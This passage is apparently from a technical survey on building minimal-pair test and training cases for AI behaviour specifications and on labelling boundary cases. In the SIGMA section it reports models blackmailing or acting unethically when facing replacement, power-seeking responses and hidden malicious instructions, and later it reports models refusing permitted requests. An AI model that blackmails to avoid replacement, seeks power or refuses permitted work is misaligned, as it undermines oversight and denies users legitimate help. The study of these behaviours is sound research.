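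| Feature edited | Right answer after editing the notes (originally "leave alone") | Right answer after editing the tax sheet (originally "mention") |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on what the user will do | Mention | Leave alone |
| Type of error | Leave alone | Mention |
| Layout | Leave alone | Mention |
| Request for no comments | Leave alone | Leave alone |

If the notes are the only pivot, adding a request for no comments seems to make no difference, because the assistant should stay silent about those typos anyway. The exception applies only when an error matters and the user has asked for no comments, and neither the notes nor their four edited copies meet both conditions. An expansion with no rule about such requests would therefore agree with all five cases, and the exception shows up only with the second pivot.

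In the full grid, the request for no comments changes the answer in four of the eight pairs that test it, so a randomly chosen pivot has a 50% chance of revealing the exception. Two pivots that differ in every other feature will always reveal it, because the error matters in one of them.

Narrower exceptions need more pivots. If the developer wanted the request to cover misspellings but not wrong numbers, both pivots in the table would miss that exception, because the error in the notes does not matter and the error in the tax sheet is a number. Five pivots are enough to catch every exception that depends on two other features, if they include all four yes-or-no combinations of every pair of features. Software testers use the same method for configuration settings.

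With four features, though, writing all 16 cases is simpler, and those cases contain all 32 edits. This becomes impractical as the list grows, since ten features give 1,024 cases and 5,120 edits. Six pivots can still include every combination of values for any two features, and they require only 60 edits.

### A deciding feature that nobody lists

These counts cover only the features on the list. If nobody had thought to include the request for no comments, the grid would have eight cases and 12 edits. An expansion could match the developer's judgement on all eight cases and still get the exception wrong.

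In Feng and colleagues' proposed process, GPT-4 varies the seeds along features that the lawyers named, so it is likely to miss any feature that none of them mentioned. Winston's arch program has the same limitation. Its descriptions leave out the height of the blocks, so it could not learn from any near miss that an arch has to be tall. Rabold notes that no general principles exist for constructing helpful near-miss explanations, and none of the methods here includes a way to test whether the list of features is complete.

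People often discover a missing feature when they try a case and the answer looks wrong. In *Using Near Misses to Teach Concepts to a Human Intelligence System*, Barnwell (2018) taught a program the concept of revenge. After three examples, the program defined revenge as one person harming another and the other harming them back. It then accepted as revenge a case in which Sue harms Mary by accident. None of the examples had dealt with intention, and the teacher had to give a fourth to correct the program.

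An early version of the program HYPO exposed a missing distinction by accident. It took a company's strong claim about secret hardware designs and changed the secret to knowledge of bank accounting practices. An earlier court decision suggested that the company should now lose. But the attorney using the program immediately saw that this knowledge, unlike the knowledge in the earlier case, was novel and impossible to learn elsewhere, which suggested a new argument for protecting it. Rissland and Ashley then gave HYPO heuristics for producing such cases deliberately.

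A developer can make accidents like that more likely by reserving some edits for people or models who have not seen the list of features. These editors change whatever they like in a seed, and the seed's author judges the result. If two cases match on every listed feature but have different right answers, the list is incomplete. Li and Zhao draw a similar distinction for failures in use. If the existing variables can explain a failure, the organisation adjusts a threshold; otherwise, it adds a variable.

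If a missing feature changes the answer in 5% of these free edits, 59 edits give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it changes the answer in 1%, the same chance takes 299 edits. Li and Zhao therefore treat a list that has stopped growing as evidence about the cases people have met so far, not as proof that the list is complete.

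## Writing the pairs, by hand and by model

Once the developer has chosen the features, people can write enough pairs of original and edited cases for a test in hours or days. Language models are much faster, but when asked for the smallest possible edit, they often produce two cases with the same right answer. When allowed larger edits, they tend to write two cases so different that almost any assistant would get both right.

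### Ten datasets edited by hand

Gardner and colleagues described the manual procedure when they introduced contrast sets. The makers of a dataset list the phenomena they want it to cover, draw pivots from its test set, and edit each pivot to vary one of those phenomena, usually so that the right answer changes. They should do this themselves, since it is hard to explain to crowd workers what a dataset should test.

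One of the datasets was DROP, whose questions about Wikipedia passages require counting, sorting or arithmetic. The editors added reasoning steps to some questions, replaced words such as "shortest" with "longest" in others, and changed the order of events. In a dataset of captioned photographs, they changed "twice the number of dogs" to "three times the number of dogs", or found a photograph with a different number of dogs.

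The rest of the text should stay as it was, including any quirks. If a model has learned to answer from a quirk in the wording, the same quirk will now lead it to the wrong answer.

Gardner and colleagues also kept models out of the editing. Writers who see a model's answers while they work tend to make edits that target that model's weaknesses. A short trial with a model beforehand to find out which phenomena are worth the effort is acceptable.

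Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 cases would take 17 to 50 hours, or about a person-week. Grammatical parses took about 15 minutes each. The models in this table were at or near the best available in 2020. The type of score varies by dataset.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited cases | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Reasoning about numbers in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 25.7 |
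| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 24.0 |
| UD English | Grammatical attachment of phrases | 64.7 | 46.0 | 18.7 |
| NLVR2 | Whether a sentence is true of two images | 76.4 | 61.1 | 15.3 |
| ROPES | Applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.2 |
| Quoref | Who or what a phrase refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 15.0 |
| MATRES | Order of events in a text | 73.2 | 63.3 | 9.9 |
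| IMDb | Whether a film review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 4.6 |

The edited cases were not much harder for people. Researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3 on original film reviews and 93.9 on edited ones. But people's scores dropped 6.8 points on Quoref, so some of the model's 15.1-point drop there probably came from harder or noisier cases.

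Later models still did worse on whole sets of related questions than on the original questions alone. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, tested OpenAI's o3-mini on the DROP contrast sets. It scored 84.3 on the original questions but got every question right in only 53.5% of the sets, compared with 39.0% for the 2020 model. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap when models answer logical questions and controlled rewrites of them. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent on only 60.3% of the question families. Its consistency rose to 85.4% with reasoning switched on, and o4-mini reached 96.9%. The best models of late 2026 are newer and may well do better.

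For a behaviour specification, the seeds can serve as the pivots. Making one edit to each of twelve seeds for each of the five features from the earlier comparison of the tax sheet and the meeting notes gives 60 edits. These take one to three hours to write at one to three minutes each, or 15 hours if they are as slow as the parses. A developer who only wants to test a boundary can therefore write them without a model, but training data may require thousands of pairs.

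### Why a model cannot simply take over

Gardner and colleagues doubted that anyone could automate the edits that change the answer. They argued that, in most cases, a program that could make these edits would already have to be able to do the task.

In the earlier example, the generator's line is at 0.35 on the importance scale and the developer's is at 0.65. When asked for a close pair, the generator writes one error at 0.30, labelled "leave alone", and another at 0.40, labelled "mention". The developer would leave both alone, so the second label is wrong and the apparent minimal pair is actually a control pair.

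More generally, suppose the model's line is at *g* and the developer's is at *t*, and the model places its two cases at *g* − *h* and *g* + *h*. Both labels are correct only if

*h* > |*g* − *t*|.

Here *h* has to be more than 0.3, so the two cases must be more than 0.6 apart, which is as wide as the gap the seeds left. A model can write closer pairs only if it can already locate the line more accurately, and the developer wanted the pairs to test whether it can.

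This circularity is easy to avoid if the model writes the text and a person supplies the answer. A model can change who will use a spreadsheet without having to determine whether the change affects the correct answer. A person can often answer a case they would never have thought to write.

### Valid edits and minimal edits

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured how well models write the smallest edits that change an answer. Ordinary text allows too many possible edits to find the smallest one that works, so they used tables small enough to list every case. In the income task, the model sees a person's age, from 17 to 96, and one of 24 levels of education, and predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. That makes 80 × 24 = 1,920 cases. The other two tasks ask whether a house costs more than $1.5 million (1,600 cases)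 and whether a patient has heart disease (1,936 cases), each based on four features.

The study tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model first answered every case, which gave a complete map of its decision boundary. It then had to revise each case so that its own answer would flip. One prompt asked only for this revision. A second also asked for the smallest change that would work, explained how to calculate distance, and told the model to place the revised case just across its boundary.

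The distance between two cases is the average change per feature, as a fraction of that feature's range. For *p* features,

*d*(*z*, *z′*) = (1/*p*) Σₖ |*z*ₖ − *z′*ₖ| / rangeₖ.

Changing a person's age from 30 to 40 and leaving their education alone gives a distance of (10/79)/2, or about 0.06.

An edit is *valid* if the model gives the opposite answer when asked about the edited case in a fresh conversation. It is *minimal* if no other valid edit is closer to the original. The *excess distance* of a valid edit that is not minimal is how much farther it is from the original than the nearest valid edit. The figures are averages across the seven models.

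| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, any change allowed | 97.1% | 95.6% | 97.9% |
| Valid, smallest change requested | 36.3% | 19.6% | 27.1% |
| Excess distance, any change allowed | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Excess distance, smallest change requested | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

On the income data, asking for the smallest change reduced validity from 97.14% to 36.30%. Across all three tasks, models found the exact minimal edit 2.89% of the time when any change was allowed and 14.9% of the time when asked for the smallest.

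The valid edits were often trivial. When asked to revise a house so that it would cost more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest change, models usually made edits too small to cross the threshold.

Mayne and colleagues looked at three possible causes. One was that a model's boundary might shift with the prompt's wording, but 91.4% of Llama's failed edits on the income data still failed under all 50 rewordings they tried. Another was that models might miscalculate the distance. This could explain some failures by the weaker models, but o3 identified the nearest of four cases in all 1,000 trials. The most likely cause is that the models did not try to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces, one of the DeepSeek models never predicted its own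 answer to the edited case, and it often described the boundary as if it were some other model's. Instructing it to make these predictions raised validity only from 21.44% to 23.34%.

These percentages may not apply to a behaviour specification. The models had to find the boundary of their own predictions, so whatever a model predicted counted as correct, even if it was wrong about incomes. With a specification, someone else sets the boundary. That might make the task easier, since the model can read the rule and the seeds. It also makes mistakes harder to catch, because asking the model again only shows where the model places the boundary. The same two kinds of failure probably occur with specifications, so a developer can check for pairs that are too far apart and for close pairs in which the right answer has not changed.

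Some evidence points to the same trade-off in ordinary text. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten open models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse the models' own predictions. When the models first had to identify the evidence behind a prediction, their edits stayed closer to the original but reversed the prediction less often. Larger models did better overall, with each doubling in size adding about 12 percentage points to the success rate. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear benefit from more capable models, but their smallest open model had 27 billion parameters, while the smallest in the later study had about one billion.

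### Feedback helps, if it comes from the right place

A writer that cannot place the boundary in advance can still find it by trial and error. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had language models revise an edit for several rounds until a separate classifier changed its answer. They compared this with a single direct request, a method from *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024). With Qwen3-32B as the writer and written feedback between rounds, edits changed the classifier's answer on 98% of film reviews, up from 68% with the single request, and similarity to the original barely changed. On news articles the share rose from 16% to 73%, but similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.54, so many of those edits were probably no longer small. Stopping at the first success was also important, because further revision sometimes undid it.

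The classifier's answer was correct by definition here, since the aim was to explain the classifier. For the tax sheet, only the developer can decide which answers are correct. If another model decides instead, the loop will find that model's boundary, not the developer's, however many rounds it runs.

Correctly labelled pairs can also be too easy. Gill and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write its own questions and edits in the style of DROP, and kept only those that one of the researchers judged valid. All five models they tested got both questions in a pair right more often when the pair was machine-written. For example, o3-mini did so for 76% of the machine-written pairs and 60% of the human-written ones. A reviewer may not notice that the machine-written pairs are easier. When researchers compared the two kinds of edit on a second dataset, about negation, they preferred the machine-written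 ones slightly more often. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2024, and newer models may write harder pairs.

### SIGMA's matched pairs

*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest recent example of machine-written pairs for a behaviour specification. An open model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote its own training data from a specification adapted from Anthropic's constitution. The process begins with 12 domains, such as medicine and education, and three sources of trouble: a malicious user, malicious instructions hidden in outside material, and a temptation for the model to misbehave.

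For each source of trouble, the model lists *behavioural contrasts*. Each describes, in at most a dozen words and with no setting, what an honest actor does and what a dishonest one does instead. The model then places each contrast in a domain and writes a scenario of one or two sentences. In a separate call, the same model removes scenarios that are repetitive or too specific. This leaves 935 "seed scenarios", which no person has approved, unlike the developer's twelve seeds.

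The model then makes eight attempts to turn each scenario into a pair of tasks, focusing on a different section of the specification each time. The two tasks should differ in one fact, so that the assistant should help in one and decline, limit its help or check something first in the other. For each task, the model also writes pass-or-fail criteria, one good response and two bad ones.

In one published pair, an assistant manages data for an ecological monitoring project. A researcher wants an analysis that uses old data, and the project lead approves it. In one version, the lead adds that the assistant may keep the old data for future queries. In the other, the lead calls it a one-time analysis and does not authorise keeping the data. Everything else is identical, including a remark that the system runs faster when it keeps old data.

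The edit is well controlled, but the case is still easy because the right answer is almost explicit in the lead's note. If the lead had approved the analysis and said nothing about keeping the data, the case would be closer to the boundary and someone would have to make a judgement.

Each pair has to pass three checks, all carried out by the same model:

- **Consistency.** The good response must meet all of the criteria, and each bad response must fail the ones it was written to fail.
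- **Agreement with the specification.** Neither the criteria nor the good response may contradict it.
- **Difficulty.** The model answers the tasks without seeing the specification, and must fail at least one criterion on at least one of them.

If a pair fails, the model receives an explanation and can revise it until its budget runs out. The 7,480 attempts produced 7,137 pairs.

None of the three checks compares the two tasks to confirm that only one fact has changed. The model has to name the fact it changed, but it could change others without naming them. The difficulty check may also let through some bad pairs, because a sensible response will fail if the criteria are wrong, and the pair will then seem difficult.

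Zhang and colleagues trained the model on the results in two ways. For supervised fine-tuning, they had it write 16 responses to each task with the specification provided, then trained it on the best one. For reinforcement learning, the reward was its score on the criteria multiplied by its score on the specification. The last column shows reinforcement learning on first drafts, with no checking or revision except to ensure the file format was correct.

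| Measure | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning, first drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests (lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 | 14.4 |
| Success on similar harmless requests | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 | 74.0 |
| Unethical acts when facing replacement (lower is better) | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 | 20.3 |
| Power-seeking responses (lower is better) | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 | 35.5 |
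| Correct answers after a user objects | 84.2 | 86.3 | 85.9 | 85.8 |

The improvements over the original model are large, especially given that the training tasks were single questions, while the first and third tests had the model act as an agent with tools. Over-refusal also stayed low, at 0.8% after fine-tuning and 1.6% after reinforcement learning, compared with 1.2% before.

The checking loop had a less consistent effect. Without it, the average rate of unethical acts across three scenarios rose from 9.0% to 20.3%, but the whole increase came from the blackmail scenario, where the rate rose from 26.7% to 61.0%. Compliance with harmful requests was slightly lower without the loop.

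These results do not show how much the pairing itself contributed. The comparison methods used 14,976 unpaired prompts, and their best reported result on unethical acts was 11.6%, but those prompts also had no criteria, scenarios or checking loop. The model was also rewarded on each task separately, with no bonus for getting both halves of a pair right. A cleaner test would train one model on complete pairs and another on the same number of tasks, each from a different pair.

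A bigger concern when checking a boundary is that the same model wrote the pairs, judged them and learned from them. As in Mazza and Levi's system, the model's interpretation of the rules decides every case, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method amplifies that interpretation. The scores in the table come from outside tests of fairly clear misconduct, so a model could do well on them and still get many finer distinctions wrong.

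### A model drafts and a person approves

A developer can use a model for the writing and still keep control of the answers:

1. A person picks a pivot and names the one fact to change.
2. A model drafts several edited versions, without suggesting an answer.
3. A program measures how much of the text has changed and highlights the changes.
4. A second model, which has not seen the instructions, lists every fact that differs between the two cases.
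5. The seed's author decides the right answer for each case, without knowing which answer the developer expected.

Naming the fact first seems to help the model too. When Gill and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to change what a sentence negates, they got their best results when it first identified what was negated, wrote a question about it, and then edited the sentence to change the answer.

For the program in step 3, Kalyvas and colleagues' measure of closeness is enough. It is

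1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer text),

where the edit distance can be the number of words added, removed or replaced.

Suppose the user's request in the tax seed reads: "Please sort the rows of this expenses spreadsheet by date. It goes to the accountant tonight." The developer wants to change what the accountant will use the sheet for but keep the sheet the same, including its wrong tax rate. A model returns these two drafts.

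- **Rejected:** "Please sort the rows of this practice spreadsheet by date. I made the numbers up, so there's no need to check them."
- **Accepted:** "Please sort the rows of this expenses spreadsheet by date. It goes to the accountant tonight as dummy data for a software test."

The rejected draft differs from the original by 13 word edits and has a closeness of 0.41. The right response is to say nothing about the tax rate, as the developer wanted, but the draft changes three facts: the numbers are now made up, the accountant is gone, and the user has asked the assistant not to check the numbers. An assistant that obeys such requests regardless of the consequences would get this pair right.

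The accepted draft adds seven words and has a closeness of 0.70. The accountant still receives the sheet tonight, but nobody will rely on its figures. If the seed's author agrees that the assistant should now leave the error alone, the two cases form a minimal pair.

The closeness score should not determine which drafts to keep. Changing "tonight" to "tomorrow" gives a closeness of 0.94, but the assistant should still mention the wrong rate, so the result is a control pair. Adding "No comments, please" gives 0.84 and may well change the answer, but it tests a different feature. Both score higher than the accepted draft. A low score is a good reason to ask for another draft, but steps 4 and 5 are still needed when the score is high.

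Step 5 takes the most human time, but it may be practical even for training data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on the pairs from a single attempt per scenario, at most 935 pairs, and the rate of unethical acts fell from 79.1% to 9.8%. A person could approve that many pairs in about 31 hours, at two minutes each.

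## Deciding the right answer for a case near the line

A pair is a useful test only if the answers labelled correct for both cases are right. Suppose the developer guesses that the assistant should stay silent about the tax sheet the user is filing away, but later decides it should have mentioned the wrong rate. Until someone corrects the label, every assistant that behaves well on this case loses a point. Such mistakes are most likely near the boundary, where the pairs are.

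Asking the seed's author for the answer usually works, but the author may not have one, and two authors may have different ones.

### Settled, unsettled and disputed cases

The seeds settle a case if every reasonable reading of them gives the same answer. Suppose that two colleagues wrote the twelve seeds together.

| Case | Answer from the seeds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The tax sheet goes to the accountant tomorrow instead of tonight | Mention the rate | Nobody needs to |
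| The user is filing the tax sheet away in case anyone ever needs it | None | The seeds' authors |
| A user wants a wedding speech shortened. The speech has the couple meeting in 2015, but an email earlier in the conversation has 2016 | None, and the authors disagree | The authors, if they want a firm line |

Whether the seeds settle a case depends on which readings of them count as reasonable. The rule "mention wrong numbers and ignore misspellings" fits all twelve seeds, so if that reading is reasonable, even the misspelt client name on an invoice is unsettled. The author can rule out that reading with a sentence explaining why the assistant should mention the tax rate. Attaching reasons to seeds therefore settles many more cases.

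The wedding speech is harder to decide. One author thinks the couple will notice the wrong year and the speaker will be embarrassed. The other thinks nobody wants a correction about one year in a warm speech. Both know the specification and the facts, so more information won't end the disagreement. They could pick an answer anyway or decide that either response is acceptable.

Part of the difficulty is that no definition covers every case that might come up, which Friedrich Waismann called *open texture* in the 1940s. Everyone can recognise a cat, but nobody has decided whether a creature that looks like a cat and then grows to an enormous size is still one. H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to legal rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly bans cars, but it is unclear whether it bans a child's electric toy car. The people who wrote the rule had not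 thought of toy cars, so they had never weighed a quiet park against children's enjoyment. Hart thought it better to make that choice when the case arises than to make it blindly in advance.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) separates two problems that call for different repairs. An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague term, like "tall", has one meaning with an unclear boundary. The rule about errors that "affect what the user will do with the work" has both problems. It is ambiguous about time, since it could cover only what the user plans to do now or also what they might do next year. The specification's writers can resolve that with one sentence. The rule is also vague about how large the effect has to be, which they will probably have to decide case by case.

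Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term *ambiguity collapse* for cases where a model picks one meaning for a word with several legitimate ones, without the argument among people that would normally settle it. In one of their examples, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depict "sex acts" and asked ChatGPT to screen the catalogue. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose a meaning to be useful. But ambiguity collapse is a problem when expanding a specification, because if the generator gives every disputed case a firm label, nothing in the output shows that those cases were disputed.

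Lawmakers may have good reasons to leave a line vague, such as letting a rule adapt to circumstances they cannot foresee or helping people with different aims agree on the wording. The evidence for the second benefit is weak in at least one setting. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) measure a policy's ambiguity by how much raters disagree about its application. They found that more ambiguous statements attracted no broader support in two large public discussions.

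Vagueness is also riskier in a specification than in a statute. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that precedents, published reasons and appeals constrain judges' choices, and that training pipelines have nothing comparable. If the specification leaves the wedding speech open, the model's training will determine what it does.

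### Turning a disagreement into a ruling

When a specification's writers want to settle a case, they can use the practical method in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026). Berlin and Swanda label conversations for content moderation at Cisco, where a definition of harassment used to be a paragraph or two. They replaced each definition with a long document that they call a constitution. The harassment constitution has more than 300 lines, including exclusions, worked examples and rulings on edge cases. Under it, harassment requires a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour.

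Most of the rulings come from disagreements between models. Models from different companies label the same few hundred conversations using the document. Where they disagree, an AI agent finds the section responsible, identifies what it leaves open and drafts an edit. A person accepts, changes or rejects the edit. The models then label the same conversations again to check that the edit has resolved the disagreement without causing new ones. Berlin and Swanda use several companies' models because models from one company tend to share biases, which makes agreement among them poor evidence that the text is clear.

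One such ruling is that a threat quoted in a news report does not count as harassing content. Another is that a user who pastes in a threat and asks the model to improve it shows harassing intent. Some of the drafted edits conflicted with earlier rulings, and the reviewer had to correct or discard those edits.

The same loop would work on the filed-away tax sheet. One model labels it "leave alone" because the user has no plans for the sheet, and another labels it "mention" because whoever opens it next year will trust the figures. The author reads both reasons and rules that the assistant should mention an error in any work the user is keeping. The author then adds the sheet and the ruling to the seeds, and has to recheck earlier labels because the ruling may reverse some of them.

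The longer documents made the models more consistent with each other. Berlin and Swanda tested this on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The largest improvement was for harassment. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about the user's intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations when given a one-paragraph definition, and in 0.4 when given the full document. For hateful content, disagreement between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000.

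These rates look small partly because harassment is rare. It makes up 0.88% of the traffic to which Berlin and Swanda weighted their results. Two models that each flagged 0.88% of conversations at random would disagree on only about 17 per 1,000, though the rate of 0.4 per 1,000 is still far below that.

They also had three annotators and three models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) read the same documents and label the intent of 392 conversations from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 each group of three disagreed on.

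| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

One ruling, on piracy, could explain much of the gap on non-violent crime. The document lists piracy as a crime, but three of the four annotators did not flag a request to download a copyrighted film for free, and about 100 other cases were similar. The three people disagreed on about 118 conversations in total. So the comparison shows that models applied a long document more faithfully than these annotators did, but it is not evidence that people are three or four times worse at judging crime.

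### What the rulings could not settle

Even with the full documents, the three frontier models disagreed 191 times on the WildChat conversations. Berlin and Swanda read a random sample of these disagreements and judged most to be ambiguous. Typically, each model relied on a different passage of the same document, and a person could choose between their answers only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

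In one case, a user asked how to build a botnet (a network of remotely controlled computers) on their own machines "for learning" and make it as hard to detect as possible. The document accepts a plausible lawful purpose. Opus accepted learning as such a purpose, while the five other models in the study treated the message as a request for help with cybercrime.

The documents include an instruction about how cautiously to flag, but the models interpreted that instruction differently too. Hart saw the same difficulty in law, where rules for interpreting other rules also consist of general words and so need interpreting themselves. If a developer adds "when in doubt, mention the error", readers will probably differ over what counts as doubt.

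A document can also produce consistent labels that are wrong. The first version of the harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures, and the resulting labels missed 65% of the harassment in HarmBench. Of the 26 missed cases, 17 were requests to fabricate defamatory material about named politicians. All four annotators had flagged 23 of the 26. After several rounds of edits to the document, the labels still missed 48%.

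### Agreement is not accuracy

In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) is more pessimistic about detailed instructions. The paper concerns a different boundary, between requirements a program can check and requirements that need judgement. A few lines of code can check that "logs are retained for twenty-four months", but no program can determine whether "the disclosure is adequate". Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) sorted hundreds of such requirements.

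Rhodes measures agreement with Cohen's *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If each person answers "leave alone" on 90% of cases, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them by chance alone. If they actually agree on 90%, *κ* is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, so their agreement is much weaker than the 90% figure suggests.

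Agreement between pairs of models, measured by kappa, was 0.92 to 0.99 on clear cases but 0.20 to 0.50 on 231 requirements from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, the US brokerage regulator. An evaluation made up of clear cases would not have revealed this lower agreement.

Rhodes then gave the four models a much more prescriptive rubric, with a four-step procedure, five boundary rules and eight worked examples. The models had split on 65% of the AI Act requirements, and with the new rubric they split on 34%. Across both regulatory texts, they now agreed unanimously on 71 requirements they had previously disputed.

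| Answers on regulatory text | Correct |
|---|---|
| Unanimous with the short rubric | 88.8% |
| The 71 newly unanimous, with the longer rubric | 57.7% |
| The same 71, majority vote with the short rubric | 49.3% |
| The same 71, always answering "a program can check it" | 74.6% |

The first two rows compare easy requirements with hard ones, so the last two are fairer comparisons for the 71. The longer rubric raised accuracy on the 71 from 49.3% to 57.7%, but always giving the same answer would have been more accurate. In 29 of the 30 errors, the models answered "needs judgement" when a program would have been enough.

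Rhodes also replaced the eight worked examples with eight others that were equally correct, and left the rest of the rubric unchanged. The models then agreed unanimously on a partly different set of requirements, and 75.9% of those answers were correct. This is a concern for a developer with twelve seeds, because it suggests that the choice of examples can move the line the models agree on even when every example is correct.

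The accuracy figures need caution, however, because a language model assigned the reference answers for the regulatory texts, so "correct" means that the four models matched another model. Rhodes also had one person label 53 FINRA rules, and the models' agreement with each other on these was again low (kappa 0.34 to 0.48). This check supports the finding that the models disagree but does not test the longer rubric. The four models are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

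Better evidence that models can agree and be wrong comes from 73 requirements for a working credit agent, whose reference answers came from the rule set's own grading method. All four models judged that a program could check 41 of them, and they were wrong about seven. One rule forbids the agent from setting a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. It looks like a simple lookup, but the agent fills in that field itself, so a program that reads it learns nothing about whether the customer consented. (The count of seven depends on treating requirements that the rule set grades both ways as needing judgement.)

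Berlin and Swanda's results do not really conflict with Rhodes's. Berlin and Swanda mainly measured whether models applied a document consistently, and people had approved its rulings one at a time, after seeing the disagreement each was meant to resolve. Rhodes wrote the examples in advance and compared the results with outside answers. In both studies, though, detailed instructions could produce agreement by steering doubtful cases to a default. Under the harassment document, readers flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present. If a developer similarly wrote "stay silent unless the error certainly matters", readers would all give the same answer about the filed-away tax sheet, but it would differ from the author's.

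He and colleagues show how rewriting a rule can improve agreement by changing the rule. They measure ambiguity as the *entropy* of the answers that a group of reasonable interpreters give to the same case:

*D* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log *P*(*y*),

where *P*(*y*) is the share who give answer *y*. With logarithms to base 2 and five interpreters, a unanimous answer has an entropy of 0, a four-to-one split has 0.72 and a three-to-two split has 0.97. They took 56 rules from an early version of Anthropic's constitution and had five open models judge whether responses complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios.

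He and colleagues then had a model rewrite five of the most ambiguous rules to lower the entropy. One rule required the assistant to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The rewritten rule required it not to "promote or condone" them, and the entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most reviewers of the rewrite saw no substantial shift in meaning, but an assistant that describes torture in a neutral tone breaks the original rule but not the rewritten one. The researchers acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee the meaning the rule's author intended.

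The same thing could easily happen to the error rule. Rewriting it as "Mention every wrong number and no misspellings" would bring the entropy close to zero, but the assistant would then not mention the misspelt supplier name.

### Where models disagree

Looking for disagreement is still an easy way to find cases that need a ruling. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* looked for it among twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. It started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "business effectiveness" and "social equity". Three models wrote requests in which two of these values conflict, producing more than 300,000 varied scenarios. The twelve models responded, and Claude Opus 4 scored each response from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). In more than 70,000 scenarios, the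 responses diverged substantially across most of the models.

To see whether these disagreements pointed to gaps in a specification, the study checked responses from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. If the specification is clear, at least one of five very different responses should comply with it. But judges found a problem with all five responses in 9.7% of the scenarios where the models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least.

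Some of the gaps were contradictions. Under OpenAI's specification, models should assume good intentions but also restrict risky information, and these conflict when a request has both a legitimate and a dangerous use. Other gaps were matters of interpretation. In one case, a model declined to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis for the user to share with friends. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the refusal compliant because an assistant may push back when a request goes against the user's interests, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged it non-compliant because users may have their own material rewritten. Across 5,000 responses, agreement among the three judge models had a kappa of 0.42.

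Some of these disagreements may not come from the text. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* notes that models can also differ because of their training data and methods, and that its scenarios were synthetic and judged mostly by Claude models. Searching for disagreement also misses errors that models share. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although their specification permits essays from any point of view and approves the tobacco company's business plan. People may doubt that the two requests are alike, but a search for disagreement would not have flagged the essay for review, because the models all responded the same way.

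The label can also depend on how many rules a developer gives the judge model at once. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's specification, either one at a time or all together. Depending on the model, judgements changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, almost always becoming more lenient when the model was given the full list. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that a response about melatonin for a ten-year-old broke the rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57.

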